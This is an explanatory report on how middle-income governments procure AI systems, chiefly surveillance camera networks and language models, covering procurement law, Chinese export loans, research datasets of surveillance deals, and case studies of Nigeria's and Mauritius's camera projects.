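# How middle-income countries choose AI suppliers, and what rules and safeguards come with the purchase

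## How governments buy AI systems and what can come with the purchase

Public procurement, the buying of goods and services by governments, now includes artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Governments there buy face recognition for police camera networks, chatbots for civil servants, and the cloud services that run them. Most of the suppliers are foreign. Chinese companies sell many of the camera networks, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements with governments including those of Chile and Kazakhstan.

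A government that buys an AI system seldom gets only the product. A loan may pay for it, the supplier's engineers may train government staff, and the supplier's terms may forbid certain uses. Some of these extras restrict the government, others restrict only the supplier, and a few restrict no one but can shape how officials work with the system for years.

Buyer governments have their own aims. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes African demand for Chinese systems to fast-growing cities, cheap credit and the absence of the political conditions that usually come with Western aid. It also cites regime survival, a motive officials are less likely to state publicly.

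### Which countries are middle-income

The World Bank sorts economies into four classes by gross national income (GNI) per person. This is the total income a country's residents earn at home and abroad, divided by the number of residents. The Bank converts the figure to dollars at a smoothed exchange rate and adjusts the class limits for inflation every July. Middle-income countries are those in the two middle classes. The limits below, from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), apply until the end of June 2027.

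| Class | GNI per person in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 or less | Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle income | $1,176 to $4,635 | Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria, Senegal |
| Upper-middle income | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mauritius, Philippines, South Africa |
| High income | More than $14,375 | Chile |

Rwanda, Uganda and Chile therefore fall outside the middle-income class and serve as comparisons. President Yoweri Museveni says Uganda has reached middle-income status, but the World Bank puts it only about $56 short (Diarra, 2026, *Museveni Says Uganda Is Middle-Income, the World Bank Says Not Yet*).

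The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries moved up an income class and none moved down in the July 2026 update. Of the countries in the table, only the Philippines moved, and the others keep their class from the World Bank's list for the previous year. A country can change class without becoming richer or poorer. Namibia dropped to lower-middle income in July 2025 after its growth slowed and the United Nations raised its population estimate. According to allAfrica's *Namibia Downgraded to Lower-Middle Income Status By the World Bank*, the new population estimate alone cut income per person by 12.9 percent.

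The classes matter here mainly because they help determine which governments can borrow cheaply. In the previous year's list, Rwanda, Senegal and Uganda could use the International Development Association, the Bank's arm for low-cost loans and grants. Kenya and Nigeria could use both that arm and the Bank's ordinary lending. The remaining nine could use only the ordinary lending. A government limited to ordinary lending has fewer sources of low-cost credit, which probably helps any supplier that offers a loan.

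### Cameras and language models

Two quite different products go by the name of AI in these purchases.

Surveillance AI is software that identifies or tracks people or vehicles, mainly from camera images. Police forces usually get it as part of a safe city system, a network of street cameras and police communications run from a control centre. *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026), a study of 11 countries by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, concentrates on face recognition and number-plate recognition in public spaces. According to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026), the study estimates spending in those countries at $2 billion or more. "Smart city" is a broader term than "safe city". It can also cover traffic lights, water and waste, so a smart city contract need not include face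 recognition.

Face recognition software finds a face in a video frame and turns it into a list of numbers. It compares that list with others made from photographs on a watchlist, and alerts an operator when the similarity passes a set threshold. A lower threshold produces more false alerts. Suppose, using invented figures, that cameras scan 200,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one passer-by in 10,000. Operators then receive 20 false alerts a day. If the threshold is lowered so that the software wrongly matches one in 1,000, they receive 200, each of which could lead an officer to stop someone.

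Officials can use a general-purpose language model to draft letters, summarise files, answer questions from the public or write computer code. Companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are known as frontier developers. Most governments use their products as hosted models, which run on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer.

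The type of AI system a government buys affects how much power the supplier keeps. Cameras and their servers are normally in the buyer's country, so police can keep using them after a dispute with the manufacturer, at least until parts or licences run out. A hosted model stops working for the buyer when the developer closes the account. Everything officials type into it also goes to someone else's servers, perhaps abroad. This raises concerns about data sovereignty, a state's practical and legal control over data about its people and institutions. Some states respond with data localisation, a requirement that companies store or process the data inside the country. A ministry can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to find the computers and staff, and no developer can switch the model off if an official misuses it.

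A government can use language models alongside camera networks, for instance when a police force uses a language model to search reports from its control centre. But a chatbot company's ban on tracking people does not apply to a camera network that the government bought from another firm.

### Five routes to a purchase

How much outsiders can learn about a deal, and whether they can stop it, depends on how the government buys the system. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2011) adopted the Model Law on Public Procurement as a template for national legislation. States may copy, change or ignore it, but its articles show what a fairly strict set of rules would let people see.

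In an **open tender**, the buyer publishes a description of what it needs and how it will judge offers. Under UNCITRAL's text, the description may not name a brand or country of origin unless nothing else would be clear enough, and companies of any nationality may bid unless the buyer declares a legal ground for excluding some. The buyer scores the bids only on the published criteria, then tells every bidder who won and at what price. It normally waits for a standstill period before entering into the contract, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision. Afterwards it publishes the winner's name and the price.

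Under the Model Law, anyone may ask for a part of the file that includes the bidders' names and the price, but only companies that took part can request the contract's main terms or a copy of the contract. A resident has no right under the Model Law to see the clause on how long the police will keep her image, though a national freedom-of-information law may give her one.

In a **direct award**, the government gives the contract to one supplier without competing bids. The Model Law treats this as an exception and requires written reasons, which any person may request. Accepted grounds include the lack of any reasonable alternative, compatibility with equipment the buyer already owns, and essential security interests. The compatibility ground lets a government cite one purchase as a legal argument for awarding the next to the same supplier. This is a common cause of lock-in, in which a buyer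 depends on a supplier because switching would cost too much.

When only one company takes part, no competitor has a right to see the contract. A rival that learns of the award in time can still complain that the government should have held a tender. The buyer may also withhold information to protect essential security interests or where disclosure would impede law enforcement, and a police camera system easily fits both descriptions. The buyer must record its reasons for secrecy, but neither the public nor the bidders can demand to see that record.

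In a **government-to-government deal**, two governments agree on a project, often with finance attached, and a ministry then signs a commercial contract with a company from the other country. Under Article 3 of the Model Law, a treaty or other agreement between states prevails over the law where the two conflict. A promise to buy from the partner country's firms can therefore override the duty to hold a tender. The article also covers agreements with intergovernmental lenders such as the World Bank. It applies less clearly to a loan contract with a foreign state-owned bank, unless the loan is made under an agreement between the two states.

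The negotiators, the finance ministries and the lender see the terms. Parliament also sees them if national law requires its consent to foreign borrowing. It may then be the only body able to object before the money is paid out, and auditors usually see the terms only afterwards.

A government can buy an AI system through a domestic company, such as a state-owned firm or a telephone operator, which buys the cameras and software from a foreign manufacturer. The government may disclose its contract with the domestic company, while that company's contract with the manufacturer stays private. Procurement law covers the second contract only if national law counts the domestic company as a public buyer, and a partly private telephone operator may not qualify. If the law doesn't apply, rival manufacturers have no procurement decision to challenge, and citizens may not learn who made the equipment.

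In a **free or discounted trial**, a ministry signs a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding, and its staff receive accounts. Because little or no money changes hands, there may be no tender, award notice or losing bidder. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a non-profit that works on public contracts, lists free pilots among the ways AI gets into government outside procurement, along with grants, academic partnerships and features built into software that offices already use. It warns that these routes leave less opportunity for oversight.

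Officials may not regard such an arrangement as a purchase. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that staff at the British technology department described its partnerships with AI vendors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as "collaborations" rather than "procurement". Britain is a rich country with a large civil service, and a smaller ministry could use the same description with fewer people to question it. Outsiders see the memorandum only if a party publishes it, and although they can object politically, there is no contract award to challenge. If staff come to depend on the tool, the later paid contract may go to the same company without a real comparison of suppliers. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) recommends open competition and a mix of building, buying and adapting, but concedes that many governments cannot yet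 buy this flexibly.

International rules offer limited help with AI in particular. The Model Law mostly covers choosing a supplier, with little on managing the contract afterwards, when questions about data and misuse tend to arise. In a note on possible updates, UNCITRAL (2026) relayed advice that it may be too early to write rules for buying AI tools, because poor specifications and failed integration so often spoil such projects. Some of those consulted doubted that the subject was relevant to developing states, but the $2 billion spent on surveillance in 11 African countries suggests that it is.

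### What can travel with the product

Suppliers often sell equipment, software, finance, training and maintenance as one package, a practice called bundling. The parts of a package differ greatly in how legally binding they are.

| What travels | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Loan conditions | The lender | The buyer |
| Contract clauses | Buyer and supplier | Both |
| Usage policy | The supplier | The buyer, as a customer |
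| Export rules | The supplier's government | The supplier |
| Technical defaults | The supplier's engineers | Nobody |
| Training | The supplier or its government | Nobody |

Of these, loan conditions bind the buyer most firmly, because breaking them can put the whole loan at risk. A tied loan must be spent on goods and services from the lender's country. According to CSIS, Chinese state loans for smart city systems are commonly tied, and state subsidies often let Huawei and ZTE charge 30 to 40 percent less than Western suppliers. Export credit, in which a state uses loans or guarantees to help foreign buyers pay for its companies' products, is also an established practice in the United States and Europe.

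A buyer can set its own rules in the contract. Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI and AI in procurement* lists data management, bias, safeguards, liability and ownership among the issues to settle. For a camera network, these include who may copy the images and who pays when a false match leads to an arrest. For a language model, they include whether the developer may train on officials' questions and in what form the ministry gets its files back if it stops using the service. If the buyer negotiates none of these issues, the supplier's standard terms are likely to apply.

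Those terms usually include a usage policy, the developer's rules on what its model may be used for. The policy binds the government as a customer, and the developer can enforce it by suspending the account. The people the policy might protect are not parties to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. A frontier developer may also have a safety framework, a published plan for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. The framework is a commitment about the developer's own conduct, which the buyer can enforce only if a law or the contract gives it that right.

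Export rules bind the seller but can harm the buyer more. If the supplier's government forbids the sale of certain chips or software to a country, the company must comply regardless of what it has promised, and the ministry has at best a claim for breach of contract. Good contracts include terms for this situation.

Technical defaults have no legal force. In a face recognition system, they include the match threshold, how many days the system keeps video and whether it logs each search. A police force can change them on the first day if its staff know the settings exist and have the administrator's password, though many forces probably leave them unchanged.

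Training works in a similar way. A course may teach operators to record a reason for every search, or only how to search faster, and either habit can persist after the instructors leave. But the supplier's nationality is not a reliable guide to how the buyer will later behave. CSIS argues that African leaders who turn Chinese systems against opponents do so on their own initiative, and that having the equipment does not prove China encouraged them. It also cites Steven Feldstein, a scholar of digital repression, who calls this kind of surveillance a "human capital-intensive enterprise" for which most African governments lack the institutions and the money. If he is right, cameras achieve rather little without trained staff, so the training may matter more than the cameras.

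## What records of deals show about who buys from whom

Researchers need a list of deals to find out whether many governments choose AI suppliers in the same way, but no official list exists. Trade statistics have no category for AI, and police contracts are often secret. According to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance, China also does not take part in international schemes for publishing aid and debt. Researchers have therefore compiled their own lists from company announcements, news reports and loan records. These lists cover surveillance systems and the infrastructure behind them, but none includes government purchases of language models.

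### The largest list of deals

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, contains the largest of these lists. The April 2025 version covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China has the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

The researchers collected the text of 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Software picked out the seller, the buyer and the year, and research assistants checked each result, which left 313 confirmed deals. The researchers then searched the websites of every company in Feldstein's report, along with news about them. This gave 15,351 more sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. Because a report about surveillance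 states might over-represent notorious companies, they also took a list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms from a financial database and repeated the search for the companies it added. To see how many deals the software missed, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected, and found two mistakes.

The list includes sales between companies, because a local firm often buys equipment and passes it on to the police. It also covers more than street cameras, including a Huawei safe city system in Laos, German security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and Israeli software that Brazil's federal police used in seizing drug smugglers' assets. For smart city deals alone, China still leads with 158, but Germany is second with 124.

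China has a modest lead in the number of deals. Of the world's 100 largest economies, 83 bought from Chinese companies and 57 from American companies.

These totals do not show that China is especially strong in surveillance, because a large exporter sells a lot of everything. To test that, Beraja and colleagues compared the deals with United Nations trade statistics for 16 product categories linked to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they checked whether any trade took place. After allowing for distance and the size of both economies, they found that China was about as likely as other exporters to sell a given country the other technologies. China's lead over other exporters was 47.4 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in those technologies. The United States had the next largest advantage, which was more than 10 points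 smaller than China's.

The paper also sorts importers by political system, using the Polity index, which runs from −10 to 10. It treats countries scoring at least 7 as mature democracies and the rest as autocracies or weak democracies.

| Average recorded deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
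| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems, but they are richer on average and buy more advanced technology of every kind. With these differences taken into account, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI, but only by 3.3 percentage points.

A buyer's political system matters more for the choice of supplier. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22.2 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. That estimate is just over twice its standard error of 10.3 points, so it narrowly meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference for American exports was close to zero.

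### Purchases in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues then asked whether governments buy surveillance AI when they face unrest at home. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. For each autocracy and weak democracy, they compared years of more unrest with calmer years, after removing changes common to all countries in a given year. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a figure varies, the chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year rose by 7.3 percentage points.

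That is a big effect if it is real. These countries average 2.2 recorded Chinese deals over 14 years, so the chance of a deal in an ordinary year is at most about 16 percent. But countries differ widely in how much unrest GDELT records, so a one-standard-deviation rise is probably rare within any one country.

The estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 4.1 points, and falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With controls for each country's own trend, its trade and its economic output, the estimate rises to between 9.4 and 9.7 points and roughly reaches the threshold. The estimate for smart city deals alone is 4.0 points, or up to 5.6 with the controls.

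The design's main strength is that it compares each country with itself over time, so a long friendship with Beijing or a harsh police tradition cannot explain why a government buys in one year and not in another. Purchases were also no higher two years before the unrest, so the governments do not seem to have already been buying more than usual.

However, a disputed election or a crime wave could lead to both protests and new police equipment in the same year, without the protests causing the purchase. Governments also usually need months or years to negotiate a large contract and a loan, so officials had probably begun work on some of these deals before the unrest started. The measure of unrest includes not only protests and assaults but also sanctions, investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval, so a link between it and purchases is weak evidence about what officials wanted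 the cameras for.

Imports of other advanced technology from China did not rise with unrest, and neither did Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction. Arms imports from China followed a pattern similar to that of surveillance AI imports. In mature democracies, unrest had no clear relation to purchases of Chinese surveillance AI. These results favour the view that governments facing unrest were looking for tools of control.

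The comparison with the United States is much less informative. The paper reports that unrest did not lead to more imports of American surveillance AI, but its estimate for American exports is higher than the one for Chinese exports, at 0.110 against 0.073. The American estimate has a standard error of 0.152, so the true American effect could be zero or larger than the Chinese one. The data therefore do not show that unrest leads governments to choose Chinese suppliers in particular.

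The study also found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the quality of elections declined more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in turbulent years. It suggests that leaders who wanted more control both bought the systems and weakened the elections, and does not claim that the technology caused the decline. Purchases of American systems in such years had a similar but less certain association with decline. For Chinese smart city deals alone, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance.

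### The trouble with company announcements

Most of the evidence for these deals comes from companies that wanted to advertise them, so a secret sale to an intelligence service will not appear. A company that publishes many customer stories will also seem to sell more than a rival that publishes few. An announcement does not prove that the system ever worked. Beraja and colleagues know the contract value for only about 5 percent of deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for the others. Deals without a known value are counted equally, whether they cover a citywide network or a minor order.

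American companies might keep quiet about sales to repressive governments, but the study cites an American company's press release about Kuwait as evidence that firms do publicise such deals. Repeating the comparison between China and other exporters without the United States also gave very similar results. However, this check doesn't address whether German, Israeli or Japanese companies are just as discreet, in which case China's advantage would look larger than it is.

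News coverage could also distort the unrest result. Some of the deals were found through press reports, and GDELT also counts unrest from press reports, so both figures can rise together if journalists pay more attention to a country in one year. The comparison with other technologies can't reveal this problem, because those figures come from trade statistics. The comparison with mature democracies is more useful, because the data for those countries come from the same kinds of source. They show no rise in Chinese deals, which makes it less likely that news coverage alone explains the pattern.

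### What the other lists count

*China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)* (Bouey, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists 155 projects financed by the Chinese state in 65 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2017, worth $4.5 billion in total. AidData and RAND, an American research organisation, built it by searching an existing record of Chinese official finance for projects that used AI or built infrastructure on which AI could later run. Because the database includes only sales with Chinese state finance, it cannot show what share of the market depends on that money.

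CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) covers only Huawei and counts 73 of its safe city agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019. The count includes memorandums of understanding as well as contracts, and agreements with private companies as well as governments. One agreement might cover a whole country or a single private commercial development.

Middle-income countries accounted for 71 percent of the agreements, as did countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". CSIS concludes that income appears to predict adoption about as strongly as the freedom rating does. A sale is therefore not necessarily a political choice, since a middle-income city may simply have a growing police budget and need cheap equipment. But the percentages alone do not establish how well either factor predicts a purchase. That would require comparing countries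 that signed agreements with similar countries that did not.

*Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, Gitahi and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Institute of Development Studies, covers a much wider range of surveillance in Ghana, Malawi, Morocco, Nigeria and Zambia. Besides safe city systems, it includes internet and mobile phone interception, social media monitoring and biometric identification. It draws on public sources such as procurement notices, export licences, company press releases and news reports.

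Under this wider definition, China is one of several important suppliers. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) reports that Chinese companies dominate safe city systems, although Egypt has adopted a package from the American company Honeywell. Huawei and ZTE are also taking over the market for phone and internet surveillance from American and European firms. American and British companies lead in monitoring social media, and Germany, Italy and Israel are the main exporters of software for hacking phones.

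The five governments bought different things. According to the Institute of Development Studies, Morocco bought a lot of internet and phone interception technology, while Zambia invested mainly in a Chinese safe city system. A study of cameras alone would miss much of Morocco's surveillance and much of what Western and Israeli companies sell. But the report's wide scope also makes it less precise. *Surveillance report opts for vague biometrics fear over specificity*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, criticises the report as unclear about which uses of biometrics it means.

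The institute's 2026 report covers only public camera systems. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in it, the South China Morning Post reports. Companies from South Korea, Israel and the United States also sell such systems, but the researchers found that Chinese companies supply the vast majority. The researchers counted $2 billion in spending, but the total is higher, according to Inter Press Service, because they found no figures for two countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine.

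Almost none of the 11 African countries the researchers studied has legislation specifically on public cameras, face recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The researchers recommend that the buyer governments pass laws that define permitted uses, limit how long suppliers may keep data and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring. They also recommend independent oversight bodies, and contracts that restrict the sharing of data across borders. A supplier could still sell a system to any of these governments before such a law is passed.

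| Record | What it counts | Countries and period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Surveillance AI deals from any exporting country | 136 importers, 2008–2021 | 1,636 deals |
| Bouey and colleagues | AI-related projects with Chinese official finance | 65 countries, 2000–2017 | 155 projects, $4.5 billion |
| CSIS | Huawei safe city agreements, including non-binding ones | 52 countries, to September 2019 | 73 agreements |
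| Roberts and colleagues | Spending on five kinds of digital surveillance | 5 African countries, to 2023 | At least $1 billion a year |
| Institute of Development Studies, 2026 | Spending on face and number-plate recognition in public spaces | 11 African countries, to 2026 | At least $2 billion in all |

Adding these totals would count some systems several times, since a Huawei network with a Chinese state loan could appear in every row. The 2026 total of $2 billion leaves out spyware, interception and identity systems, so comparing it with the 2023 figure of $1 billion a year could wrongly suggest that spending had collapsed. For Nigeria, the institute put known contracts at $2.7 billion or more in 2023, and at just over $470 million under the narrower definition of 2026.

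Estimates of China's reach vary for the same reason. In *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review sponsored by the British foreign ministry, Hicks (2022) found estimates that the AI surveillance parts of Chinese smart city projects had reached between 47 and 65 countries, and that Chinese smart city technology in general had reached more than 100.

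### Does China push these systems, or do buyers seek them?

Some writers attribute the spread of Chinese cameras to Beijing's policy, and others to demand from buyers. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "push", which can mean either that Chinese officials press a government to buy, or that cheap loans and low prices produce sales that would otherwise not happen or would go to another supplier.

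There is very little evidence that the Chinese state presses developing countries to adopt surveillance technology. Hicks found no reports of it, and found a few accounts in which officials said no one had pressed them to buy from Chinese companies. The Institute of Development Studies reports that Malawi was the only one of the five countries in the 2023 study to turn down the safe city package that Chinese companies proposed.

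This evidence is limited because diplomats apply pressure in private, and an official who gave in to it has little reason to say so. Hicks also reviewed existing reports, and the people who wrote them may not have asked about pressure. Still, the claim of pressure needs at least some documented cases to support it, and so far it is based mostly on inference.

*The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) emphasizes that African governments mostly decided for themselves to spend Chinese loans on communications. It describes the loans as a diplomatic tool for strengthening relations with those governments. The loans went to both authoritarian and more democratic countries, but Ethiopia received almost half of the approximately $6.8 billion in verified communications loans between 2000 and 2016.

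Although Beijing was the largest lender, the Ethiopian government chose a different supplier for each job. Chinese companies built its telephone and internet network, but the American National Security Agency had trained its intelligence officers to intercept communications, and the government bought software from European companies to spy on opponents abroad. Gagliardone argues from this case that even a country with limited technical skills can use its foreign partners to its own advantage.

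Bulelani Jili's *Africa's Demand for and Adoption of Chinese Surveillance Technology* (Atlantic Council, 2023) examines the reasons governments give for buying Chinese surveillance technology. Kenya had suffered attacks by Islamist militants, while Uganda and South Africa pointed to crime. Officials also saw the systems as a way to improve poor digital infrastructure. In Johannesburg, Huawei cameras work alongside equipment from Hikvision, another Chinese company, and Vumacam, a local firm. This mix of suppliers would be hard to explain if Beijing had imposed a plan.

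The reasons officials give in public may not be their real ones. The 2026 Institute of Development Studies report found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. It also found them in Zambia and Senegal, which it describes as facing no terrorist threat or serious crime problem. Inter Press Service reports that the authorities in Mozambique placed cameras where political opposition is concentrated. These findings are consistent with governments seeking the systems, but suggest that some do so for political control or, as some researchers in Hicks's review propose, for the mere appearance of security.

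One argument for a supply-side effect is that Chinese state credit helps Huawei and ZTE undercut their Western rivals. The Institute of Development Studies found that Chinese banks offered governments large loans for safe city packages. Jili, who stresses African demand, agrees that low-interest loans from the Export-Import Bank of China were crucial in making these systems affordable for African governments. A ministry may be able to finance only one system, and Jili warns that accounts of African choice become romantic if they leave out what limits it.

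Chinese companies also have an advantage from their home market. In earlier research, Beraja and colleagues found that firms with Chinese police contracts gained access to government data, such as street video, that they could use to train their software. Those firms later became more likely to export. Demand from China's police could therefore have made its companies more competitive abroad without any pressure on foreign governments.

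Suppliers' marketing also influences purchases. Gagliardone observes that Chinese officials avoid presenting their country as a model for other countries, while Huawei and ZTE advertise their systems as unusually effective at keeping order. Some of that advertising is impossible to check. CSIS describes a Huawei presentation in which "citizen satisfaction" in an unnamed city rises from 60.2 to 98.3 percent, with no source or date.

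The pattern does not seem to result from Western companies holding back and leaving sales to Chinese ones. Only three of the 23 American companies in the economists' data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced restrictions on sales of this kind. American exports already leaned towards mature democracies before the first of those restrictions in 2018.

The data give the loan argument little support. Beraja and colleagues tested whether countries that received more Chinese aid were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and found almost no relation. When they counted only direct financing, they estimated a rise of 3.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of financing, with a standard error of 2.1, which is weak evidence of an effect at most. Both tests use country totals, which include money for roads and power stations as well as cameras. They cannot detect whether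 a particular police contract came with a tied loan, so credit may still have decided individual purchases.

Buyers' demand explains the timing of China's surveillance exports better than decisions by Chinese officials or banks do. If they were setting the pace, Chinese infrastructure investment would probably have risen along with surveillance exports in years of unrest, and it did not. But demand for surveillance does not explain why autocracies and weak democracies lean towards Chinese suppliers, since they could buy cameras from German or American companies, as some do.

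The researchers disagree about whether a country's political system affects its choice of supplier. Gagliardone, citing Feldstein's report, writes that political system seems unrelated to whether a country adopts AI surveillance or which companies supply it. The economists started from Feldstein's sources and found that political system matters little for adoption but considerably for the choice of a Chinese supplier. When they use only the deals from Feldstein's sources, their estimate for Chinese exports drops from 22.2 to 16.6 points and is no longer clearly different from zero, so some of the disagreement comes from which deals were counted. The economists' answer is more convincing because they used a larger list of deals and included a comparison with other technologies, though it depends on what companies chose to announce.

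On balance, the evidence suggests that most governments wanted these systems for their own reasons, and that price, credit and Chinese companies' experience at home helped decide who supplied them. Researchers don't know how many purchases would have gone ahead without the credit, because the lists contain almost nothing about the offers that governments refused, the bids that lost or the terms of each loan.

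## Nigeria and Mauritius: camera networks paid for with Chinese loans

Nigeria and Mauritius are the two biggest buyers in the Institute of Development Studies' 2026 report. It puts Nigeria's spending at more than $470 million and Mauritius's at $456 million, according to Inter Press Service. Both countries used credit from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state-owned bank that finances Chinese exports, for their purchases. The loan terms below come from AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer's credit for Nigeria National Public Security* for Nigeria and *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project* for Mauritius.

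| | Nigeria | Mauritius |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | ZTE | Huawei, through Mauritius Telecom |
| Supply contract | August 2010 | December 2017 |
| Loan agreement | December 2010 | April 2018 |
| Amount of the loan | $399.5 million | $73.7 million |
| Borrower | The government | Mauritius Telecom, with a state guarantee |
| Interest rate | 2.5 percent, fixed | 2 percent, fixed |
| Grace period | 7 years | 7 years |
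| Maturity | 20 years | 20 years |

During the grace period the borrower pays interest but none of the sum borrowed. The maturity is the time until the last repayment.

The institute's totals for Nigeria and Mauritius are close, but Nigeria's matches the price of a single contract from 2010, while Mauritius's matches 20 years of lease payments. Those payments run into the late 2030s, so the Mauritian government has not yet spent the full amount.

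### Nigeria: a network that stood idle

Nigeria's contract with ZTE was for a National Public Security Communication System, and cameras were only one of its five parts. ZTE installed about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos. It also built a national voice and data network with room for 1.5 million lines, video conferencing for police commands, police databases and an emergency call service. China Eximbank lent 85 percent of the $470 million price, and the government agreed to pay the remaining $70.5 million.

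TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) describes this project as central to the institute's $470 million figure for Nigeria. If that is right, the figure overstates what the country spent on surveillance AI, because much of the project's money went on telephones and databases, and AidData's description of the cameras does not mention face recognition. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend* reports roughly 10,000 smart cameras in Nigeria, five times as many as the loan paid for. Later purchases could explain the difference, but then Nigeria's total spending should be well above $470 million.

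AidData mentions no tender for the contract. In 2011 Nigeria's House of Representatives investigated whether the award had followed due process. In 2014 the Federal High Court ordered the country's financial crimes agency to look for corruption in the award. In 2019 the court allowed a campaign group, the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project, to investigate how the government had used the loan. AidData does not report the outcome of any of these inquiries.

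ZTE finished the work in 2012 or 2013, and the communication network then lay idle for years because it cost so much to run and maintain. Vandals damaged it badly. The News Agency of Nigeria reported that almost all the camera equipment had disappeared or been hit by cars. In 2018, the government announced a plan to revive the system.

ZTE's managing director at the time, Hao Fuqiang, welcomed one House inquiry and said the company had delivered what the contract required, according to Nigeria Communications Week's *$470m CCTV Project*. He may well have been right, because AidData attributes the network's idle years to running costs, and a supplier can fulfil a contract that leaves the buyer without money for upkeep.

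Nigeria had to repay the loan whether or not the network worked. By the end of 2020 it had paid about $181 million, roughly half of it interest. If it has kept to the same schedule, it still owes about $123 million, with the last payment due in September 2030. The House is investigating again. *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme* (Diarra, 2026) reports an inquiry in November into a police camera network for the capital, which is probably the same project.

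Despite these troubles, the government signed another China Eximbank loan in late 2021 for an electronic border system, with Huawei's Nigerian subsidiary among the contractors, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $172.7 million loan for E-Border Installation*.

### Mauritius: a lease worth six times the loan

Mauritius had already bought police cameras with interest-free loans from the Chinese government. AidData notes that staff had to search all the video by hand. The police were discussing an upgrade when Huawei submitted an unsolicited bid in 2015 for a much larger safe city system. In its 2016 budget speech, the government promised cameras to fight crime and drugs and to manage traffic.

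Several people interviewed by the Mauritian scholar Roukaya Kasenally doubted that a small island with little crime needed such a system. In *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, she suggests that Mauritius's dispute with Britain and the United States over the Chagos Islands made closer ties with China attractive. The timing fits, but she cites no official who gave this as a reason. Mauritius also had another willing lender in India, which financed its light railway.

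The Mauritian government chose Mauritius Telecom, the partly state-owned telephone company, without a tender. It relied on an exemption in procurement law for purchases that protect national security "where the Prime Minister so determines". An informant told Kasenally that the company had taken part in the first discussions in 2015 and joined a delegation to China.

Mauritius Telecom bought the equipment from Huawei and leased the system to the police. The police agreed to pay $410 million for cameras and a command centre and $46 million for radios. They later added $9.3 million for steel poles, because the electricity poles in the original plan were unsuitable. The total, $465.3 million before tax, is more than six times what Mauritius Telecom borrowed from China Eximbank.

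At 2 percent interest, with equal repayments after the grace period, Mauritius Telecom would pay the bank about $94 million over the life of the loan. That is a fifth of what the police pay for the leases over a similar period. Part of the difference goes to maintaining the system and covering the share of Huawei's price that the loan did not. China Eximbank's buyer's credits typically cover 85 percent of a project's cost, according to SAIS-CARI's *Research Guidebook* (2020), a manual from a research programme on Chinese lending to Africa. If that share applied here, Huawei's contract was worth about $87 million.

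In L'Express' *In the Safe City project, things are being done on the sly* (2018), Osman Mahomed, then an opposition member of parliament, compared a rumoured loan of 3 billion rupees with a lease of 15 billion and called the project a "cash cow" for Mauritius Telecom. He asked why other telephone companies had not been able to compete, why the state had guaranteed the debt of a company it called private, and whether the cameras could become a political weapon at election time.

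The national auditor had similar concerns about the price. Lex's newspaper column *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers of the Director* quotes the auditor's finding that the police produced no evidence that anyone had checked whether the lease payments were fair.

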